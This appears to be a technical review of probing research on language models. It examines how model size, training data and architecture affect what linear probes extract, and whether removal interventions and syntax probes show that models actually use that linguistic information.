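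In *Beyond IceBERT*, the 378-million-parameter encoder scored 73.4 on a test of grammatical acceptability, and the 136-million-parameter one scored 67.5. A second run of the larger encoder, with the same recipe and even the same seed, scored 3.1 points higher than the first, which is more than half the 5.9-point gap between the two sizes. On part-of-speech tagging, the two runs were within 0.1 points of each other. These scores come from fine-tuned encoders, but probing scores could vary just as much between runs, and a study with one run per size would not reveal that variation.

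### Holmes and its 59 models

In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues (2024) made the broadest probing comparison so far. They first reviewed 274 probing studies, which together covered 289 tasks and 161 models. Only three of those models had been tested on more than a fifth of the tasks. BERT had been tested on 72% and RoBERTa on 42%. These counts run to August 2023 and support the complaint by Xia and colleagues that the field was concentrating on BERT.

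Their benchmark, Holmes, has 208 datasets in five groups: morphology, syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. For each dataset, the researchers trained a linear probe on the last layer of a frozen model, using five random seeds for the probe. They tested 59 models and ranked them by mean winning rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats on a dataset, averaged over all datasets. For example, a model that beats 30 of the 58 others on a dataset has a winning rate of 52% there. This puts very different tasks on a common scale, but it ignores the size of a lead, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of twenty points.

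Waldis and colleagues examined the effect of size in two model families. Pythia is a series of left-to-right models trained on the same text. T5 combines an encoder with a left-to-right decoder, so it is the closest thing in the comparison to a size series for encoders. Winning rates rose with size from about 20% to 60% for Pythia and from about 40% to 70% for T5. On morphology and syntax, both families started low, jumped at around 0.5 billion parameters (Pythia) or 1 billion (T5), and then improved slowly. On semantics, reasoning and discourse, they started higher and improved more steadily.

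The results do not show how much of this rise is due to wider vectors. Selectivity averaged 0.31, which is good, but to save computing time the researchers ran this control only on models with 10 to 200 million parameters. The jump on morphology and syntax occurs in larger models.

Architecture mattered more than size. Among models with up to 220 million parameters, five encoders had an average winning rate of 52%, compared with 21% for six left-to-right models. The gap was widest on morphology and syntax, where many tasks label single words. An encoder's vector for "the" can include information about the noun that follows, which a left-to-right model has not yet read when it computes its vector. For the 20 most common words in the part-of-speech datasets, BERT and RoBERTa gave more accurate and more stable results than even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. Plotting both kinds of model on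 one size curve would therefore make size seem to have almost no effect on results for these tasks, so each kind needs its own curve.

Differences in instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions and good answers, can also be mistaken for an effect of size. Developers often release tuned and untuned versions of the same model. In eleven comparisons, none of which involved a pure encoder, tuning raised the winning rate by an average of 10 points on morphology and 5 on syntax, and lowered it by 3 on semantics. The effect on morphology ranged from a loss of 8 points for a 7-billion-parameter model to a gain of 41 for a 20-billion-parameter one. Waldis and colleagues thought that larger models benefit more, but the models also differed in their tuning data. One tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gained 10 points overall, and another lost 2.

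### Grammaticality in 25 left-to-right models

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a much simpler probe on a much wider range of model sizes. They tested 25 left-to-right models from five families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, to see whether the last-layer vector for a sentence's final punctuation mark indicates whether the sentence is grammatical.

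Their mass-mean probe has no weights to train. One averages the vectors of the grammatical sentences, averages those of the ungrammatical ones, and subtracts:

θ = (mean of grammatical vectors) − (mean of ungrammatical vectors)

Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the averages are (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5). Then θ is (2, −1). For a new sentence with the vector (0.5, 0.2), multiplying each number by the matching number in θ and adding the results gives 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. This is positive, so the probe classifies the sentence as grammatical. θ still has more numbers in a wider model, but the probe cannot adjust them to fit individual examples, so differences in width are less of a concern than with a trained probe.

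In the first experiment, they computed θ from examples in linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, then tested it on all 67 groups of BLiMP sentences. As a control, they repeated this with shuffled labels for every model. A probe succeeded on a group if it was more accurate than the shuffled version by a significant margin of at least 5 percentage points.

The success rate rose from 13.4% of the groups (9 of 67) for the smallest Pythia model to 94.0% (63 of 67) for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. Every model except the smallest succeeded on at least 27 groups. In a second experiment, Li and Kim used 40 BLiMP groups, computing θ from one group and testing it on others. Model size accounted for 59.0% of the variation between models in success rates at the end of the sentence, and 51.5% at the word where the sentence becomes ungrammatical. The rest must come from other differences, such as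 training text and model family.

The threshold for success is low. A probe that is right 56% of the time can pass if the shuffled version is right 50% of the time. In five of the strongest models, successful probes averaged only 66.6% accuracy on English sentences. As models grew, many groups may have moved from just below the threshold to just above it, so the rise in the success rate from 13.4% to 94.0% may exaggerate how much clearer the distinction became.

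The probe may also detect something slightly different in small models. Li and Kim recomputed θ from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe relying on probability would make errors. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model, and nearly all the successful probes remained successful, except in the smallest models. In those models, the original probe had probably relied partly on how likely a sentence was.

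They also compared the probe with the usual BLiMP probability scores. To make the two comparable, they counted how often the probe gave the grammatical sentence in each pair the higher score. Across models, the probe's result ranged from 13.4 points below the probability result to 6.89 points above it, and the difference correlated strongly with the logarithm of model size (0.791). Since probability scores on BLiMP level off at a fairly small size, the gap probably closes because the probe's scores continue to rise. (The next section describes a comparison of 32 models that asks whether the two kinds of score go together.)

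How large a model must be before a probe beats probability depends on the probe. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary linear probe on 50,000 sentences and damaged copies of them, with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They used the best layer of each model, usually one in the middle. This probe beat probability on BLiMP in left-to-right models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, while the simpler probe on the last layer tended to beat it only in the larger models.

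Wang and colleagues tested their English-trained probe on six other languages, measuring how often it scored a random acceptable sentence above a random unacceptable one, with 0.5 as chance. Their results include two pairs of different-sized models, each pair from a single developer. From the 2-billion to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the score rose from 0.69 to 0.83 in Swedish and from 0.61 to 0.70 in Japanese. From a 1-billion to an 8-billion-parameter Llama, it rose from 0.68 to 0.74 in Swedish but fell from 0.59 to 0.58 in Russian. The larger model did better in every other language, so size seems to help grammatical information carry over between languages, though unevenly.

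### Size and the amount of text

Liu and colleagues' experiment separates the effects of model size and training data most cleanly, although it uses sentence probabilities instead of probes. They trained left-to-right models of five sizes, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 3 billion tokens of Chinese books. Each of the 20 combinations had three random seeds, and each model was trained for one pass over its text. They tested the models on a Chinese counterpart of BLiMP with 118 groups of 300 sentence pairs.

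With 3 billion training tokens, accuracy was 69.9% at 14 million parameters, about 75% at 70 million, 80.3% at 160 million and 83.0% at 1.4 billion. Increasing model size from 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters added less than a point. The largest model did as well as published models with 32 billion parameters, but native speakers scored higher, at 94.6%. When the researchers tested the English Pythia models on BLiMP, scores also levelled off between 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

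In the same grid, going from 10 million to 100 million training tokens raised accuracy by an average of 14 points. Going to 1 billion raised it by a little over 5 more points for most models but by 10 for the largest. A sweep with only 100 million tokens would thus have understated the benefit of size, because the largest model had not yet been trained on enough text to use its capacity. Repeating the same text can partly replace adding new text. The 160-million-parameter model scored 73% after one pass over 100 million tokens, 77.3% after four passes, and 78% after one pass over 1 billion.

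Overall grammar scores can level off as models grow even when scores in some areas of grammar do not. On Chinese quantifiers, the models trained for the experiment stayed at chance at every size, while the published Qwen2.5 models rose from 31.5% at 0.5 billion parameters to 71.2% at 32 billion. Size may be the reason, but the Qwen models were also trained on far more text.

### Grammar and factual knowledge

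If grammatical ability levels off early as models grow, larger models may be using their extra parameters for something else. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) argue that these parameters store facts. They compared 23 left-to-right models from seven families, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, on standard benchmarks. They measured linguistic competence by averaging scores on tests of vocabulary, grammar (BLiMP) and meaning, and measured memorised facts using trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions.

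The logarithm of model size explained 81% of the variation in the factual score and about 50% of the variation in the linguistic score. In the fitted lines, a tenfold increase in size was associated with an increase of about 14 points in the factual score and 7 in the linguistic score.

These slopes are weak evidence about knowledge, because a point on a trivia quiz and a point on BLiMP are not the same amount of anything. The linguistic average also combines tests that behave very differently, as the results for one family, Qwen2.5, show:

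| Parameters | Grammar (BLiMP) | Meaning | Memorised facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 81.8 | 55.3 | 20.3 |
| 1.5B | 82.5 | 66.0 | 33.7 |
| 3B | 72.7 | 72.0 | 39.9 |
| 7B | 82.3 | 76.8 | 38.0 |
| 14B | 83.2 | 78.0 | 45.4 |
| 32B | 82.9 | 80.7 | 42.9 |

Apart from one unexplained dip, grammar scores barely changed over a 64-fold increase in model size. Scores for meaning rose by 25 points, slightly more than scores for facts. The split in this family is therefore between grammar and the other two, rather than between language and facts. The tests of meaning also require a model to answer a question in a set format without any examples, so a small model might fail them even if it has the linguistic knowledge.

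Collado-Montañez and colleagues also grouped the models into small, medium and large. Large models showed no statistically significant gain over medium ones in either score, so this test does not support their view that factual knowledge keeps growing after language ability has levelled off. There is firmer evidence that left-to-right models with a few hundred million parameters have largely learned the grammar BLiMP tests, which agrees with the Chinese results.

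### Pruned and compressed models

Researchers can remove parameters from a large model instead of training smaller ones. The vectors stay the same width, so every version can have the same probe. Nikoulina, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2021) did this with RoBERTa in *The Rediscovery Hypothesis*, one of the few sources of evidence about size in encoders. They trained the encoder on Wikipedia text, removed a share of its weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained it again. They repeated this with different shares and probed each resulting model.

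RoBERTa could lose up to 60% of its weights and still predict hidden words almost as well. Beyond that, its predictions got worse, and probe scores fell with them. Scores for parts of speech fell slowly, while scores for constituents fell much faster. Nikoulina and colleagues concluded that a small model is enough for simple properties but more complex ones need a larger model.

Average part-of-speech scores also did not show some of the damage from pruning, because accuracy fell most on the words that were rarest in the pretraining text. Pruning may harm the vectors of rare words most, or it may harm all vectors equally and the probe may make up for the loss on common words because it is trained on many labelled examples of them. In the second case, comparing average scores would understate the effect of size.

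A pruned encoder keeps all its layers and the full width of its vectors, so it differs somewhat from a small one. Its probe scores fell together with its ability to predict words. The experiment therefore links probe scores to how well an encoder does its pretraining task, and to size only because heavy pruning makes it worse at that task.

Quantization also compresses a model, by storing each weight with fewer bits. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) applied three quantization methods to left-to-right models from three families. The methods reduced a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 6.1 gigabytes to between 2.1 and 4.0. The researchers then probed the models with FlashHolmes, a version of Holmes that uses one thirty-second of the training examples and about 3% of the computing.

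Of the three quantization methods, AWQ and SmoothQuant largely preserved probe scores, while GPTQ lowered them, especially for discourse, reasoning and morphology. The paper's opening summary attributes such losses to compression in general, but the detailed results tie them mainly to GPTQ. Models with about 1 billion parameters also kept their probe scores in most areas, although their vectors predicted the brain activity of people listening to stories clearly less well than those of 3-billion-parameter models. Storing weights less precisely does not by itself remove linguistic information, so the number of bits in a model is a poor guide to probe results.

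### Encoder families for a clean sweep

Two recent model families come close to a proper size sweep of encoders. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduced Ettin, a series of English encoders in six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, all with the same design and trained on the same open data. Each encoder has a matching left-to-right model, so researchers could compare the two architectures without the differences in training text that complicate the Holmes results. On GLUE, a set of applied language tasks, the average score rises from about 79 for the smallest encoder to about 92 for the largest.

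The Icelandic encoders in *Beyond IceBERT* have the same six shapes. For each size, the table gives the standard training run, the number of passes it makes over the 9-billion-token corpus, and the number of parameters in a linear probe for 17 tags.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | Training tokens | Passes over the text | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12M | 7 | 256 | 1.0B | 0.1 | 4,369 |
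| 25M | 10 | 384 | 2.0B | 0.2 | 6,545 |
| 59M | 19 | 512 | 4.8B | 0.5 | 8,721 |
| 136M | 22 | 768 | 10.9B | 1.2 | 13,073 |
| 378M | 28 | 1,024 | 30.2B | 3.4 | 17,425 |
| 1B | 28 | 1,792 | 80.0B | 8.9 | 30,481 |

In the standard runs, larger encoders also train on more tokens, so comparing those runs does not isolate the effect of size. Three of the project's runs allow a closer comparison because each trained on 9.5 to 10.9 billion tokens: the 59-million-parameter encoder's longer run, the 136-million-parameter encoder's standard run and the 1-billion-parameter encoder's shortest run. The largest of these encoders has 17 times as many parameters as the smallest.

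After fine-tuning, the benefit of size depended on the task. From 136 million to 1 billion parameters in the standard runs, part-of-speech accuracy rose from 97.4% to 98.0%, while the score for grammatical acceptability rose from 67.5 to 78.6. Scores on an Icelandic test of ambiguous pronouns stayed at chance up to 378 million parameters and reached 59.2% at 1 billion. Although these scores come from fine-tuning rather than probing, the pattern resembles that in pruned RoBERTa, where the simplest property was also the least sensitive to size.

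Neither project trained probes on its encoders, and apparently nobody else has published a probing sweep of either family. Ettin is the better starting point because its models were all trained on the same data and the standard English probing tasks apply to it directly. Its vectors range from 256 to 1,792 dimensions, so a study could reduce them all to 256, probe an untrained copy at each size, and run the same tasks on the matching left-to-right models. The main obstacle is measuring variation between random seeds, which would require training every size several times.

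## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Even a perfect size sweep would show only what a probe can extract from each encoder, and researchers usually want to know more than that. In one BLiMP pair, "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" is grammatical and the version with "aggravates" is not. One might make three different claims about a model and this pair:

- **Extraction:** a probe can tell from the model's vectors that "prints" is plural.
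- **Dependence:** changing that information in the vectors would change the model's choice of verb.
- **Behaviour:** the model gives "aggravate" the higher probability.

Finding that the vectors show a plural subject does not establish that the model uses this information or that it picks "aggravate", the verb a plural subject requires. Later layers may never use the information, or the probe may have relied on a feature that merely accompanies it. A model can also depend on number and still pick the wrong verb, by taking the number from "vase", the nearest noun. And a model that prefers "aggravate" only because it is the more common word picks the right verb without depending on the subject.

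*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, accepts probes as evidence that information is present and as a source of hypotheses, but not as evidence that a model uses the information.

### Properties a task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a model classify them. They trained other models on equally many ordinary pairs. They repeated this procedure for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

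The table gives probe accuracy for one of the paper's models, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Ordinary pairs | Property held constant | Ordinary pairs, no pretrained word vectors | Property held constant, no pretrained word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
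| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference. Probe accuracy fell sharply without the GloVe word vectors the models started with, so much of the information came from those vectors. But even models that learned their word vectors from scratch encoded the useless property well enough for a probe to beat chance.

In an artificial version of the task, models judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. It was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it far more often than chance. When they shortened the model's vectors, accuracy on the task stayed the same, but the probe detected the "c" less well. A larger model may therefore score higher on a probe partly because it has room for information it does not need.

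The experiment shows that a model does not always depend on a property that a probe can extract from its vectors. BERT may still depend on tense, since tense helps predict hidden verbs. To find out whether BERT depends on a property, researchers have to change BERT's vectors and see how this affects its behavior.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT's vectors and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. They located the property with a linear probe. The probe's weights for a label form a direction w, and its score for that label depends only on how far a vector h extends along w. Subtracting that part leaves the probe nothing to read:

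h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

If h is (3, 1) and w is (1, 1), then h · w is 4 and w · w is 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2 × (1, 1) = (1, −1). The probe's score for h′ is 1 − 1 = 0, and it would be 0 for any other vector altered this way. A new probe might still find the property along another direction, so the researchers trained one on the altered vectors, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a probe did hardly better than always choosing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.

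Removing enough directions will harm BERT whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows their results for the last layer of BERT-base when the word is masked. With nothing removed, BERT predicted about 57% of the words correctly.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Always choosing the most common label | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after random removal |
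|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 820 | 71.2 | 11.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 675 | 78.3 | 13.2 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 240 | 84.4 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Names | 95 | 90.7 | 86.1 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5 | 59.3 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2 | 58.5 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

Probe accuracy poorly predicts how much removing a property affects word prediction. The probe for the start of a phrase was 26 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, but removing that property barely affected word prediction. The probe for names was less than 5 points better than the same baseline, yet removing names lowered word prediction accuracy by 9 points. We can't tell from this experiment whether BERT-base uses grammatical links, because its vectors have only 768 numbers and removing 820 directions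 erased all the information in them.

The result for the 12 parts of speech is the most convincing because the damage was specific. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, while nouns lost only about 9 points. Random removal did not reduce accuracy on determiners. In the published examples, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final", so it apparently no longer distinguished places that need a grammatical word from places that need a content word.

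A small effect is harder to interpret than a large one. BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last. Removing them did the most harm in layers five to seven, which fits this explanation. A model may also store the same information twice. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers recovered most of it. Barez and colleagues therefore warn that a model may still use information even if removing it leaves performance unchanged.

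Removing a property also doesn't always do the most harm in the layer where it is easiest to extract. Part of speech is easiest to extract from BERT's lower layers, but when the words were visible, removing it did the most harm in layer 11 of 12. *LEACE* (2023), which uses a different removal method, also reports that the effect is concentrated there.

### What else a removal takes away

Kumar and colleagues showed that a linear probe's reliance on correlated features also undermines removal. In the earlier example of four nouns, the first number marks subjects, the second marks position before the verb, and the probe's direction is (1, 1). Removing that direction gives:

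| Noun | Original vector | After one removal |
|---|---|---|
| Subject before the verb | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Subject after the verb | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Object after the verb | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Object before the verb | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The removal is incomplete, because the first number still separates the subject after the verb from the object before it. It also erases all information about position from the vectors of the other two nouns. A second round would remove the direction (1, −1) and turn all four vectors into (0, 0). If the model then failed at its task, a researcher might conclude that it needed information about which nouns were subjects, when it needed only their position.

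The random control does not solve this problem, since removing random directions is unlikely to remove as much information about position. Elazar and colleagues used a second control, in which they attached the correct label to each altered vector and retrained the prediction layer. If removing the label did all the damage, restoring it should repair the damage. With the 12 parts of speech as labels, accuracy on hidden words rose to 66.5%, well above the original 57%, so the label gave BERT information about the hidden word that it could not get from the context. This extra information could make up for other damage, so the recovery is weak evidence that the procedure removed only the label.

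Newer methods remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which is the average vector for that label minus the average for all the others. In the example, subjects average (2, 0) and objects average (−2, 0). The difference is (4, 0), so mean projection removes the first number and leaves position intact. LEACE also uses the labels, and is proven to prevent any linear probe from recovering the property.

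In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy with the words visible, which is 94.1% before anything is removed. The first figure in each cell is the accuracy after removing the property, and the second is the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

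| Method | Type of grammatical link | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original study | 7.1 / 12.3 | 12.3 / 56.5 | 61.9 / 89.7 |
| INLP, repeated | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

In the repeated INLP experiment, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties. The procedure needed more rounds than before, and for the 45 tags it removed 765 of the 768 directions. Removing that many random directions leaves almost nothing, so random removal was no longer an informative control. With the newer methods, targeted removal always did noticeable harm, while random removal did almost none.

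These results support the original conclusion that BERT depends on part of speech and grammatical links, but the effect is much smaller. Removing the types of grammatical link caused a loss of 87 points in the original study, compared with 15 using mean projection and 7 using LEACE. Most of the original loss probably came from unintended damage to other information. BERT could also see the words it was predicting, so these figures reflect how it reproduces a word more than how it infers one from context.

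The newer methods only partly answer the objection from Kumar and colleagues. In the example, mean projection left information about position intact because position was balanced between subjects and objects. In real English, most subjects come before the verb, so the average subject and object representations would also differ in position, and the method would remove some of that information.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both kinds of failure. They gave BERT sentences such as "the boy with the keys [mask] the door" and altered the number of the subject in the vector for the masked verb. Completeness is how fully the intended change took place. Selectivity, which here has nothing to do with control tasks, is how little the change affected another property, the number of the noun just before the verb. Separate probes measured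 both, trained on data in which the two nouns' numbers were unrelated. Reliability is the harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

A method with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.6 has a reliability of 1.08 / 1.5 = 0.72. A method that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of 0, so its reliability is also 0.

No method was reliable in every layer. Removal methods, including INLP, were far less reliable than counterfactual edits, which change the vector so that it encodes a plural subject instead of a singular one. The more reliable methods also changed BERT's choice of verb more. Canby and colleagues conclude that the criticism of removal does not apply to interventions in general. They did not test mean projection or LEACE, so it is still unclear whether those methods would be as reliable as counterfactual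 edits.

All these intervention experiments used BERT, so they cannot show whether encoders that are larger or trained on more text depend on more linguistic properties.

### Representing a feature and preferring it

A related question is whether an encoder prefers linguistic features when it learns a new task, and there is evidence about the role of training text here. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) fine-tuned the twelve MiniBERTas and RoBERTa-base on tasks with two equally good solutions. In one task, the label was 1 if the main verb ended in "-ing", as in "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not "Cats who are eating mice purr". Every training sentence labelled 1 also contained the word "the", and none labelled 0 did, so an encoder could learn either the rule about verbs or the rule about "the".

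The two rules gave opposite answers on the test sentences. The score was the correlation between the encoder's answers and those of the linguistic rule, so 1 means that the encoder always followed the linguistic rule and −1 that it always followed the surface rule. Pairing four linguistic features with five surface features gave 20 such tasks. The researchers also fine-tuned each encoder on each feature alone, to check that it could learn the feature without a competing one.

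Nearly all the encoders passed this check for most features, but those trained on less than 100 million words did poorly on two linguistic features, recognising adjectives and one particular construction. Yet the encoders trained on up to 1 billion words generally chose the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base, trained on about 30 billion words, chose the linguistic rule with any regularity, and it still often chose the surface rule.

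Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a few training sentences with ones that fitted only the linguistic rule. Encoders pretrained on 1 billion words switched to that rule when these sentences made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the examples. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never fully switched. More pretraining thus strengthened the preference for the linguistic rule well before encoders adopted it without such examples.

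This may explain why, in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, performance on applied tasks kept improving after probe scores had levelled off. The extra text may teach an encoder which of its features to rely on. The evidence is limited because the check fine-tuned the whole encoder rather than probing frozen vectors, and because RoBERTa-base also learned from other kinds of text. Encoders rarely relied on sentence length but strongly preferred capitalisation to grammar, so the amount of text needed also depends on the competing feature.

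### Syntax probes and BLiMP scores in 32 models

If probes for syntax measure knowledge that models use, models with higher probe scores should also make better grammatical choices. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. Of these, 21 process text from left to right, 7 are encoders and 4 are versions of T5.

They trained three probes on sentence trees from the Penn Treebank:

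- The structural probe learns syntactic distances, as before, here from vectors compressed to 256 numbers.
- The orthogonal structural probe learns the same distances but keeps the vectors at full width.
- The head-word probe predicts which word each word depends on, so it also has to get the direction of the link right.

To reduce the influence of word meaning, they subtracted each word's starting vector from its vector at the layer being probed. They chose the best layer for each model, applied the probes to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, and recorded the share of links each probe recovered.

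A model with generally better vectors might do well on both tests even if syntax had nothing to do with it. The researchers therefore added a control probe, which predicts how far apart two words' GloVe vectors are, using only pairs with the same part of speech. They then fitted this equation across the models, with and without the last term:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (share of links recovered) + β₂ × (control score)

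The table shows the results with one probe at a time. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if there were no relationship. Adjusted R² is the share of the variation in BLiMP accuracy that the probe explains, corrected for chance, so it can fall slightly below zero.

| Probe | Slope | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
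| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control, on the structural probe's layers | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| Control, on the head-word probe's layers | 0.043 | 0.031 | 0.117 |

A slope of 0.133 means a model whose probe recovers 10 percentage points more of the links would score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the syntax probes had a significant relationship with BLiMP accuracy, but one version of the control did, with a tiny slope.

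Agarwal and colleagues tested 13 areas of grammar separately and found one significant link after correcting for the number of tests. Both structural probes predicted accuracy on anaphor agreement, the choice between words such as "himself" and "themselves". But the control probe, which was designed to have nothing to do with grammar, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms about as well, so a single link of this kind is weak evidence that the models use the syntax the probes find. For subject-verb agreement and filler-gap dependencies, where one would most expect sentence structure to matter, the structural probes' slopes were slightly negative and not significant.

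Most links in a sentence don't affect the choice BLiMP tests, so the researchers also looked at critical edges, the links on which the choice depends. In the sentence about the prints, the critical edge joins "prints" to "aggravate". They took four difficult groups of pairs, two on agreement and two on filler-gap dependencies, and measured how often the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed, the probe at finding the critical edge and the model at choosing the right sentence. In three of the four groups, this happened between 40% and 60% of the time for most models.

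How often the probe and the model can agree depends on how often each succeeds, so agreement near 50% does not by itself show that their outcomes are unrelated. Suppose a probe finds the critical edge in 90% of the sentences and the model chooses correctly in 50%. Their outcomes would match in 60% of cases if the model succeeded only where the probe did, and they could not match in fewer than 40%. A correlation between the two outcomes would be more informative because it takes each success rate into account.

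The last analysis compared sentences within each model. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 groups had at least five models, out of 32, with significantly higher structural-probe scores on the pairs they got right. This is the strongest part of the negative result because it does not rely on comparing a few dozen very different models.

### Other explanations for the missing link

The regression across models showed no significant link, but the data are also consistent with a fairly strong one. The structural probe's result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.08 to 0.57. The true uncertainty is larger because many of the models belong to the same few families and are not independent.

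BLiMP scores may also have varied too little among the models. Agarwal and colleagues make this point about the head-word probe. Grammar scores level off at around 400 million parameters, and most of the 32 models are larger than that. Among models that have nearly all learned the grammar, the remaining differences may come largely from noise or from the scoring method. Left-to-right models were scored by ordinary sentence probabilities and the others by pseudo-log-likelihoods. Three of the encoders were ELECTRA models, which learn to detect replaced words rather than fill in hidden ones.

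The two measures do move together among models that differ more, such as the MiniBERTas, whose structural-probe and BLiMP scores both rose with the amount of training text. More training could explain both increases, so this does not show that the links the probe finds cause the higher BLiMP scores. Still, the lack of correlation among well-trained models should not be generalized to all models.

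Alternatively, the models may represent syntax in a way these probes cannot read. The structural probes assume that distance in a tree corresponds to distance between vectors in a single layer. A model could instead spread the information over several layers or store only what a particular choice requires. It might also use a different grammatical analysis from the Universal Dependencies trees that the probes were trained on. In those trees, the subject of "have alarmed" attaches to "alarmed", although "have" is the word that must agree with it. Agarwal and colleagues excluded such sentences from the critical-edge test, but the overall link scores include them. A probe for grammaticality itself, such as Li and Kim's, avoids the assumption about trees.

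These explanations weaken the claim that probing is uninformative about behaviour, but they do not show that it is informative. The RoBERTa encoders trained on shuffled groups of four words had almost the same probe scores as normally trained encoders but scored 24 points lower at choosing verbs, a gap too large to be explained by a narrow range of scores.

### Testing behaviour instead

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that targeted tests such as BLiMP "remain the gold standard", and Xia and colleagues likewise advise shifting towards behaviour. These tests don't use a trained probe, so they avoid the problems that come from one. Their weakness is that they rely on sentence probabilities, which also reflect how common the words are and how plausible the meaning is.

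Minimal pairs cancel much of this, but the words that differ can still decide the result. Suppose frequency alone makes a model's log-probability for "aggravate" 2 higher than for "aggravates", and the subject shifts this gap by 1 in the grammatical direction. With a plural subject the gap is 3, and the model correctly favors "aggravate". With a singular subject the gap is 1, so the model still favors "aggravate", which is now wrong. A test with only plural subjects would score this model at 100%, while a balanced test would score it at 50%, no better than chance. Measuring how much the gap changes between singular and plural subjects would show that the model is sensitive to number but that frequency has a larger effect.

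Nonsense sentences remove semantic cues in behavioural tests as well as in probing. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes an experiment in which Gulordava and colleagues replaced the content words in agreement tests with random words of the same grammatical form. Recurrent networks lost only a little accuracy, so word associations cannot explain most of their success.

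Millière describes a more fundamental objection to probabilities from Leivada, Dentella and their colleagues, who argue that grammaticality is an absolute judgment, not a comparison, and that nobody can measure the same probabilities in people. But asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical also tests its ability to interpret the question, and can underestimate its grammatical competence. Millière replies that relative probabilities still show which grammatical differences a model is sensitive to. This is a sound defence of minimal pairs as a test of sensitivity, though it means giving up the claim that they measure grammaticality itself.

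Correct choices also don't show how the model made them. Millière reports that Lee and Schuster tested GPT-2 on sentences like "Mary promised John to defend herself", where another noun stands between the pronoun and the subject it refers to. GPT-2 performed at chance, because it tended to make the pronoun agree with the nearest noun. It was almost perfect on sentences without the intervening noun. A test with only these easier sentences could not have distinguished this shortcut from knowledge of the rule.
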